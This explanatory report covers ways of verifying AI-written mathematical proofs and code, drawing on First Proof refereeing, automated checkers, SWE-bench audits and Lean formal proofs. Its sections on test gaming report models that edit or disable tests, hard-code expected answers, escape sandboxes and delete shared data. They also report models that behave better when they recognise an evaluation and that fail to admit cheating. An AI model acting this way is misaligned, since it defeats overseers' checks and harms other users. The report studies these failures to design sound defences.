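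OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its proofs on February 14. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially thought the proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong based on the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five of the other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

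For some problems, OpenAI's staff had used their own judgment to choose the best of a few attempts. This kind of selection favors proofs with errors the judges can't see. But OpenAI did not say whether it chose the proof of problem 2 this way, and one withdrawn proof isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The wider group had more people, more time and the official solution, so it is unclear which mattered most.

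Other proofs from this round were also hard to judge. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts disagreed about the validity of one of six apparently correct proofs by Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system. Models had made crucial mistakes deep in tedious calculations and had cited published results as though they were stronger than they are. More time helps experts find the mistakes in the calculations, and search helps them check the citations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said that no human who understood the terminology would make some of these mistakes, which fits Bowkis and colleagues' description of alien errors.

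### The refereed rounds

For the second round, in June, the organizers recruited 30 mathematicians as expert referees, who met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Three referees were available for each problem, and the organizers assigned two or three to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees did not know which system had written which solution. They could ask one another mathematical questions only for clarification and had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then combined their reports into one decision per solution.

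| Editorial decision | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

When referees were unsure how serious a mathematical error was, the organizers asked them to imagine that a competent specialist had repaired it. If the referee would not need to check the repair, the error counted as minor. This rule is useful for other grading projects because it replaces a vague word with a question an expert can answer.

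The disagreements the organizers describe were mostly about how serious a fault was. One referee asked for minor revisions to a solution to problem 1 that another thought was essentially flawless. The referees debated longer over a solution to problem 8 that presented a key claim as a known fact. One of its citations covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the board rejected the solution.

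Search can reveal many of the errors. One solution to problem 4 cited a published paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, but the paper contains no such theorem. A solution to problem 10 used a false definition and cited a paper written before the concept existed in that setting. A solution to problem 5 made a subtler error, claiming that a real result holds everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). One referee identified this error, which the organizers thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate. Search would have found the correct theorem, but the reader would still have had to understand why the difference mattered.

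The referees also noticed that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Experts who save time by skipping what looks standard may miss these gaps. A grader with limited time should ask for a full justification wherever an answer uses such a phrase at a difficult point.

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that mathematicians took hours to decipher them. A grader in a hurry might have rejected these, so giving graders more time can also lower the false rejection rate.

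If every referee worked eight hours on both days, the group spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. Running the four AI systems cost about $9,100, from $117 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for a system from the University of California, Los Angeles. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the referees' time would be worth $48,000, roughly five times the cost of running the systems, though First Proof actually gave the referees modest research funding.

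For the third round, in October, First Proof (2026) again brought 30 reviewers together for two days, this time to grade solutions from five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so that reviewers could criticize the writing without marking down the mathematics. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without additional software, solved seven.

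The second round shows that experts with two days and clear instructions can find many serious errors in AI proofs. But none of the three rounds compared the referees' judgments with a stronger check, so their false acceptance rate and the number of errors they missed are unknown.

### Checking proofs in small blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used the second-round referee reports to test an automatic checker. Their method keeps the proof in ordinary mathematical language but gives it some of the structure of a formal proof, which a computer can check mechanically. It has four steps:

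1. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks. Each block has its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and lists the other blocks it relies on.
2. The model checks each block separately, taking the conclusions of the blocks it relies on as given.
3. The model turns the objections into a verdict, using a chosen standard of strictness so that a typo need not fail the proof.
4. The model repeats the check several times, and the proof passes only if no run finds an error.

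In one competition proof, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma relied on the false inference that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set could contain 1 and −2. The checker noticed the mismatch when the two statements were next to each other in one block.

For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs contained very many errors, then kept only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 errors in total. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the same model reading the whole proof. About 77% of the block method's objections matched an error in the referee reports, compared with 76% for the whole-proof reading.

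*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposed rejecting a proof if any one of several AI checks finds an error. Here, more runs under this rule raised the block method's detection rate from 66% to 71% and hardly changed the plain reader's. As in Litvak's tests, running the same model again uncovered little that was new.

The test had only 24 errors, so the block method's advantage amounts to about three more errors found. The test also left out the proofs on which the referees disagreed, which are probably the hardest to check. Because the referee reports served as the answer key, flagging a real error that every referee missed would count as a false alarm. On a larger set of 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes, the block method beat the plain reader, but it missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs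 with a smaller model.

Barkallah and colleagues did not give the blocks to human graders, so it is unknown whether experts find more errors when they read a proof in this form. A developer could test this by giving half of the experts only the original proof and the other half both the original and the rewritten version. The second group needs the original because the model may repair a gap without marking the change, or introduce a new error, while rewriting the proof.

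### How research can strengthen a wrong belief

Search helps only if people use it to look for reasons why an answer might be wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a language model. In the first, 192 participants could talk to GPT-3.5 before answering, and half also saw the model's arguments for both choices. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. People who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model.

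The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers asked 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each choice was correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave their final estimates. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

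The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer without research would have done about as well. In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was correct.

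The research questions GPT-4 suggested were also often unhelpful. For the 12 questions it got wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Following the others took time and may have made participants feel they had checked the answer properly.

The participants were not experts in these subjects, so the results don't show that a surgeon would do as badly on a question about surgery. Recchia and colleagues say that the bias may be weaker in expert judges. But an answer that draws on several fields often takes experts outside their own, where they may be in much the same position as the freelancers. A developer can reduce the risk by asking graders to write down what evidence would show that the answer is wrong, and then look for it. A grader who runs out of time should be able to mark the answer as unresolved instead of approving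 it. The experiments did not test either measure.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with a language model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, answers tended to be less accurate after longer conversations with the model, and people who didn't consult it at all did best. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This works as long as the model is usually right, but it doesn't protect against errors that people can't see.

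### Experts working with AI critics

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The models in that study are long out of date, but it is still common for an AI to suggest errors and a person to decide which are real.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in proofs written by AI. Two of the researchers, both trained in mathematics, confirmed 26 and dismissed three. The AI judge had flagged those three because it compared the proofs with a human proof that covered an additional case, which the problems had not asked for.

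Critics can also find errors in work that people have already checked. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems into a language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations by hand. They then had AI models from two companies audit them. The audits found mistakes that the human review had missed in 11 of the 50 translations (22%), and the researchers confirmed and fixed them. In seven other cases, the models found that the published paper had left out a condition without which the theorem was false, though most of these omissions were trivial.

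In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), a mathematician describes having AI check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a paper he had co-written, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time.

In all three cases, people checked only the errors that the AI critic had flagged, so the results show how many flags were false but not how many errors the critic and the experts both missed. To measure the missed errors, a developer would have to plant errors in the work and have the same kind of experts grade it with and without the critic.

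Critics do worse when an error is unfamiliar. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an invalid proof by Aletheia from the first round of First Proof. Its fatal error was well concealed, and GPT-5.4 had trouble refuting it because counterexamples were scarce on the web and missing from the model's knowledge. The model was likely to object instead to an assumption that specialists accept by convention. An expert would dismiss that objection, but might then conclude that the critic had found nothing serious and approve the proof.

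### Whether to judge before seeing the critique

A search found no study comparing graders who judged an answer before seeing a critique with graders who saw the critique first, but a simple calculation suggests that the order could matter a great deal. Suppose an expert working alone misses 40% of errors. A critic flags 66% of errors, as the block method did, and the expert accepts 90% of its justified objections. If the expert reads the whole answer before seeing the critique, and the critic's misses are independent of the expert's, about 16% of wrong answers pass (0.40 × (1 − 0.66 × 0.90)).

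An expert who sees the critique first may read less carefully. If they miss 60% of errors on their own reading, 24% of wrong answers pass. If they check only the critic's objections, 41% pass, slightly more than with no critic.

It therefore seems best for the expert to record a verdict and reasons first, then read the objections and decide whether to change the verdict. The developer can compare the two verdicts to count how often the critic corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. This order does not fully protect the expert from being swayed. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also committed to an estimate before seeing the model's answer and still drifted toward it, though most had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

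The critic should give the location of each suspected fault and the reason for suspecting it, but no overall verdict. An expert may take a report of no errors as evidence that the answer is correct, although the critic may simply have the same blind spot as the expert. Gonzalez and colleagues found that AI judges score university-level proofs higher than human experts do, which is another reason not to show the graders an AI's approval. The developer can also plant a few false objections to learn whether experts accept any objection the critic raises.

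### Keeping tools from sharing the model's errors

A critic built on the same model that wrote the answer is likely to miss the same mistakes. Using a model from another company helps somewhat, but Kohli found that such models often make the same mistakes too. For example, three of the four systems in the second round of First Proof were what mathematicians in this area call harnesses, in which one chatbot answers a question and another checks the answer, often over several exchanges (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The harnesses tried to check their citations, but referees still found many false or missing ones.

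Tools that don't rely on a model's opinion are safer. A program can open a cited paper and display the relevant page for the expert to read. A calculation on small cases gives the same result whichever model wrote the proof. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, a system that opens cited papers and checks mathematics and numbers mechanically. If a model writes the code for a calculation, an expert should check that the code tests the right claim.

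The developer should also keep the critic used in grading separate from any critic the model can consult while writing or that contributes to its training reward. Otherwise the remaining errors will mostly be ones that the critic misses.

Something like this may already be happening among human authors. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that many mathematicians now run their drafts through AI before posting them. In 656 papers posted before August 2026, an AI search for counterexamples found major errors in 6.0% and minor ones in 30.5%. In 137 papers from August and September, the shares were 1.5% and 16.1%. The papers probably improved, but AI checks will also give increasingly favorable results as authors use AI to remove the errors it can find. The recent sample is also small, and 1.5% of it is only two papers.

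### What training does to the benefit

The four-kind example shows how time and tools might affect a model trained on the experts' verdicts. Suppose the expert gets three times as long, and each third of that time gives the same independent chance of finding an error. The pass rate for slow-to-check errors then falls from 60% to 22%, and the rate for plain errors falls almost to zero. In the same example, search cuts the pass rate for specialist errors from 40% to 10%, and a critic that can recognize some errors in shared blind spots cuts the pass rate for such errors from 95% to 50%.

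| | No help | More time | Time and search | Time, search and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, original model | 20.3% | 12.9% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| False acceptance rate after one round of training | 52.8% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Gap closed | – | −8% | −15% | 43% |
| Wrong answers approved per 1,000 after training | 97 | 72 | 52 | 19 |

More time and search together nearly halve the number of wrong answers that reach users, so they are worth having. The false acceptance rate still rises, as it did with the checklist, unless some tool also exposes errors in shared blind spots. A critic with the expert's blind spots would leave the results close to those in the third column.

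These pass rates are hypothetical. Neither the First Proof rounds nor the studies of block checking and critics trained a model against the improved grading, so they can't show how much giving experts more time and tools narrows the gap in practice.

### Choosing answers for the long check

Experts can't spend 12 hours on every answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model about 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within a day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which is normal for new research. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts as thoroughly as First Proof's second round would take about 8,700 hours. However, 42% of the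 results came with complete formal proofs, so experts have less need to read those arguments line by line.

To lower the false acceptance rate, experts should save the long check for answers that have passed a shorter one, since they have already rejected the others. Good candidates are answers that graders disagree on, that call a difficult step standard, or that other work will depend on. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for mathematics, offers a simple way to find disputed answers. At least three experts graded each problem from First Proof's first round, and the researchers recorded the result as inconclusive unless all of them agreed. Experts could also decline a problem outside their field.

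As with a panel's verdicts, a random sample of the approved answers should also get the long check, and the model must have no way to identify the sampled answers.

A penalty can make a small sample matter more in training. Suppose an approved answer earns a reward of 1, a share *a* of approved answers get the long check, the check catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, and each wrong answer it catches earns −*P* instead. A wrong answer that always passes the short check then earns, on average,

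1 − *a* × *c* × (1 + *P*)

If the developer checks 10% of approved answers and catches 80% of the wrong ones, a penalty of 11.5 brings this average to zero, so the model gains nothing by giving the wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A larger penalty makes declining the better choice.

Large, rare penalties make training less stable, and they also apply to correct answers that the long check wrongly rejects. If the check rejects 10% of the correct answers it examines, a penalty of 11.5 lowers the average reward for correct answers from 1 to about 0.88. The penalty has no effect on errors that the long check can't find, because *c* is zero for those errors.

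First Proof's third round used negative scores for a similar reason, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Anthropic's system, Siege, attempted five of the ten problems and solved three. It scored zero on each of the five it declined, and the referees had five fewer proofs to read.

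## Replacing judgment with tests and proof checkers

Even with more time and better tools, experts still judge answers by reading them, so they can approve a wrong answer that is convincing. In some fields, a computer can instead check answers by running tests or a proof checker, and the training score it produces is called a verifiable reward. Persuasive writing doesn't raise this score, but someone still has to choose the tests or state the theorem, and that person may have blind spots.

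### Scoring a program

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a real problem and the project's code as it stood before a human developer fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of tests that decide the score. One group fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the problem. The other group passes both before and after, so a failure there means that the fix broke something else. A training reward can work the same way:

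1. The developer puts a fresh copy of the old code on an isolated machine.
2. The model reads the description and changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. A script adds the tests and runs them with a time limit.
4. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Comments in the code and any explanation that comes with it don't affect the test results, though a confident account of why the fix works may sway a reader.

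This protects the training reward, though not the people who read the code later, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed.

### Scoring a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. The reward takes five steps:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean.
2. The model writes a proof of that statement.
3. A script confirms that the model has not changed the statement or the definitions behind it, added assumptions, or left a placeholder where a step should be.
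4. Lean breaks the proof down into basic logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one.
5. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

Lean's kernel doesn't accept the phrase "by a standard argument" in place of the argument itself. It checks every step, including the routine-looking ones that Greiffenhagen's referees tend to skip. Unless the kernel has a bug, an accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from Lean's few basic axioms. It doesn't guarantee that the statement means what its author intended, or that the result is new or interesting.

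Formal proofs used to take experts far longer to write than ordinary ones, but AI is quickly reducing that time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Many of the results in OpenAI's October release also came with complete formal proofs.

### A program that passes every test

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The model's program only checks whether the year is divisible by 4.

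| Year | Correct answer | Program's answer | Among the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leap year | Leap year | Yes |
| 2000 | Leap year | Leap year | Yes |
| 2023 | Not a leap year | Not a leap year | Yes |
| 2024 | Leap year | Leap year | Yes |
| 1900 | Not a leap year | Leap year | No |

The program passes all four tests but is wrong about 1900. The tester included a century year, but picked one that is a leap year. A tester who thinks only of recent and near-future dates could try all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 without finding the error.

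Random tests over a wider range do better. The program is wrong about 3 years in every 400, or 0.75% of them. If a program is wrong on a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests expose it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For the leap-year program, 34 tests (the average number in Wen and colleagues' reference check) would expose the error 23% of the time, and 400 tests would do so 95% of the time. If *n* random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about 3/*n* of inputs. This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way, and only if nobody has used the tests to train or select the program.

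### What training does to a fixed set of tests

An expert may catch an error one day and miss it the next, but a fixed set of tests normally produces the same result for the same program every time, so a wrong program either always passes or never does. If a new model reproduces only the programs that passed, every wrong program it writes will also pass, and the false acceptance rate rises to 100%.

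The table makes the same assumptions as the four-kind example, including that the grading rejects 10% of correct answers.

| | One expert | Tests that pass 10% of wrong answers | Tests that pass 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, original model | 20.3% | 10% | 2% |
| False acceptance rate after one round of training | 52.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap closed | – | −89% | −89% |
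| New model's answers that are wrong | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong answers approved per 1,000 after training | 97 | 100 | 22 |

Both sets of tests look very bad when judged by the gap closed, although the new model makes far fewer errors with either set than with the expert. For fixed tests, the number of wrong answers approved is a better measure. The first set approves about as many wrong answers as the expert does, because the expert at least catches some of the new model's errors. The developer still needs a reference check to count the errors that remain.

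### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 code changes written by AI (METR, 2026). Of these, 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. To see how consistent such decisions are, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score.

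Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Accepting a change that works but is badly written does not count as false acceptance, so the share of passing changes that were wrong is probably well below half.

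The newest of the five models in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

A rising test score can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its changes passed without solving the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

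### Tests that demand the wrong thing

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The tests or the task description had a serious fault in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. Those make up 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the 362 tasks outside the audit.

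More than a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details of the original fix. In one task, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 19% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

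In training, such tests would reward a model for remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that leading models had seen at least some of the tasks and their solutions. In one task, a model could pass the tests only by adding a new parameter that the description didn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

METR, by contrast, found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one of the 27 tasks where its maintainers looked at failures. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up.

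OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Software engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found it in 4.1%.

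Developers worry more about tests that check too little than about tests that are too strict, because lax tests let wrong answers through. Lax tests are also harder to find, since people notice when a strong model keeps failing a task but have no obvious reason to investigate when it passes. Audits should therefore include a random sample of solutions that passed.

### How often models game their tests

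A model can also pass by attacking the test instead of doing the task. Hamin and Edelman searched old evaluation records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body. They report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that some models had looked up solutions they weren't supposed to have. Others had exploited a flaw in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks inside a test.

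Successful cheating appeared in 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of computer security exercises, and in about the same share for SWE-bench Verified. The share was 4.8% on an internal security benchmark, where models crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman treat all three figures as lower bounds.

The true rates may be far higher, at least for security exercises. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the average model passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Successful cheating accounted for about 15% of these runs, roughly fifty times CAISI's rate for Cybench. The studies used different models and conditions, so this difference doesn't show how much cheating CAISI missed.

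*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without anyone having to judge each case. Each of its programming tasks has a test that contradicts the task description, and models are told to follow the description, so they can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of realistic tasks in which one test expected a wrong value, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On small, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected value.

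The behavior has continued in newer models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined for cheating attempted it in security exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

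The most recent comparison shows very large differences between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, adds the rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

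| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. It would have received full marks on a test that measured only free space.

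These low rates may not hold elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from another benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The two models tie in Gray Swan's results. In one task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look more honest in evaluations than it is in ordinary work.

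Human reviewers of such runs can be misled too, since persuasive writing can sway them even though it has no effect on a test score. The post's author at first took some of the flagged runs for false alarms because Fable 5.2's description of its solution gave different numbers from those in its code.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Proof checkers leave less room for gaming, but a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. Some of these mistakes do little harm in training. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. If the author forgets "positive", the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so no model can earn a reward by proving it.

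The dangerous mistakes are those that make a theorem easier to prove. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. An author might write that for every *n*, there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, with (*q* − *p*)² ≤ 4. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But if the author declares *p* and *q* as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean rounds negative differences up to zero, so 7 − 11 = 0. Any two different primes above *n* then satisfy the condition if *q* is the smaller one. The proof now needs only the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and the model would get full marks for a conjecture it hadn't proved.

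Even a few such mistakes can matter, because models prove easy statements more often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are accidentally easy, and a model proves 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. It produces 45 proofs of accidentally easy statements and 95 proofs of faithful ones. About 32% of the accepted proofs therefore don't prove what was intended, even though only 5% of the statements were faulty.

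Of the translations of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, 22% still had mistakes after human review, which is the best available figure for how often people misstate theorems. It isn't clear how many of those mistakes would have made a theorem easier to prove. The theorems came from difficult modern mathematics, where a statement can depend on a long chain of definitions, and a fault in any of them changes its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to state correctly because it needs only whole numbers and powers.

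The model that writes the proof should not also write the statement, unless someone else reviews the statement before the reward counts. Otherwise training will favor statements that look right but are easy to prove.

### Hiding the tests

The simplest defense against gaming is to keep the tests where the model can't see or change them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. The models also solved fewer of the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating, probably because developers use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access reduced cheating most in Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code that recognized the tests.

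A reasonable compromise is to let the model work with one set of tests and base the reward on another set that it never sees. This doesn't help when the tests cover too little of the required behavior. SWE-bench Verified already hides its tests, and maintainers still rejected about half of the changes that passed.

The hidden tests must also be out of reach of a model that looks for them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the model use a weakness in its isolated environment to read files outside it. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation.

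### Offering an honest way out

Models cheat less if they can report that a task is impossible. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, the cheating rate on realistic tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Stricter instructions gave uneven results. On small tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain if it found a faulty test cut cheating from 92% to 1%. On realistic tasks, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. Kouremetis found that prohibitions and threats of failure reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

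These experiments changed the instructions for models that had already finished training. During training, a model that stops instead of cheating gets no reward unless the developer rewards stopping, so changing the instructions would not remove the incentive to cheat. The developer could include some deliberately impossible tasks and give the full reward only for reporting the fault. Asking the model afterward whether it cheated cannot replace this, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

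A second model can also look for cheating in the records. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on small tasks but only 42–65% on realistic ones. A monitor is also a judge that reads the model's work, so using its verdict in the reward brings back the problem that tests were meant to avoid.

### Generating more tests

A computer can generate thousands of inputs, run both the new program and a slow but trusted one on them, and compare the results. Even without a trusted program, the tester can check properties that any correct answer must have. For example, a sorting program should return the same items it received, in sorted order. The main limitation, as the leap-year program shows, is that a person still chooses the range of inputs.

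Wen and colleagues' control run, which rewarded true correctness instead of success on the two easiest tests, offers some evidence that fuller testing helps.

Software engineers can find missing tests by planting errors, a method called mutation testing. They make small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and count how many of the altered programs fail the tests. The count should exclude changes that don't affect the program's behavior. If 30 of 100 faulty versions pass every test, the developer can examine those 30 and write tests that catch them. As with human graders, the results are little help in judging how well the tests catch kinds of error that nobody planted.

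### Restating the task independently

A second, independent translation of a theorem into Lean can expose a misunderstanding in the first. A second mathematician translates the theorem without seeing the first version, and someone then tries to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If the first version of the twin prime conjecture used natural numbers and the second used integers, the proof attempt would fail and reveal the problem. Two people who make the same mistake will still agree, so the second translator should ideally have a different background or use different definitions.

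The *Annals* audits are the best evidence for this kind of checking, but the AI models examined existing translations instead of writing new ones, so a true restatement might reveal more mistakes or fewer.

The same approach works for programs. A second engineer can write tests from the task description alone, and would then have no reason to call a function named "get_annotation". If the original fix fails the new tests, or if a good alternative solution passes them but fails the old ones, either the description is unclear or one set of tests is wrong.

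### Having experts review the specification

Reviewing a specification usually takes much less expert time than reviewing every answer. Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times during training. If five experts each spend an hour reviewing the task description and tests, that takes five hours, whereas reading every answer at half an hour each would take 500 hours. But an error in the specification does more damage than an expert's misreading of one answer, because a faulty test can produce the same wrong verdict on all 1,000 attempts.

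Experts also miss errors in specifications, as SWE-bench Verified shows. To create it, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. At least 82 of those 500 had serious faults. The second audit, of SWE-Bench Pro, used a more thorough procedure. Five engineers examined each suspicious task and formed their own judgment from the description, the tests and the original fix before they saw the AI's analysis. OpenAI found that the engineers identified 249 broken tasks, while the AI-assisted review identified 200. Nobody has measured how many faults both reviews missed.

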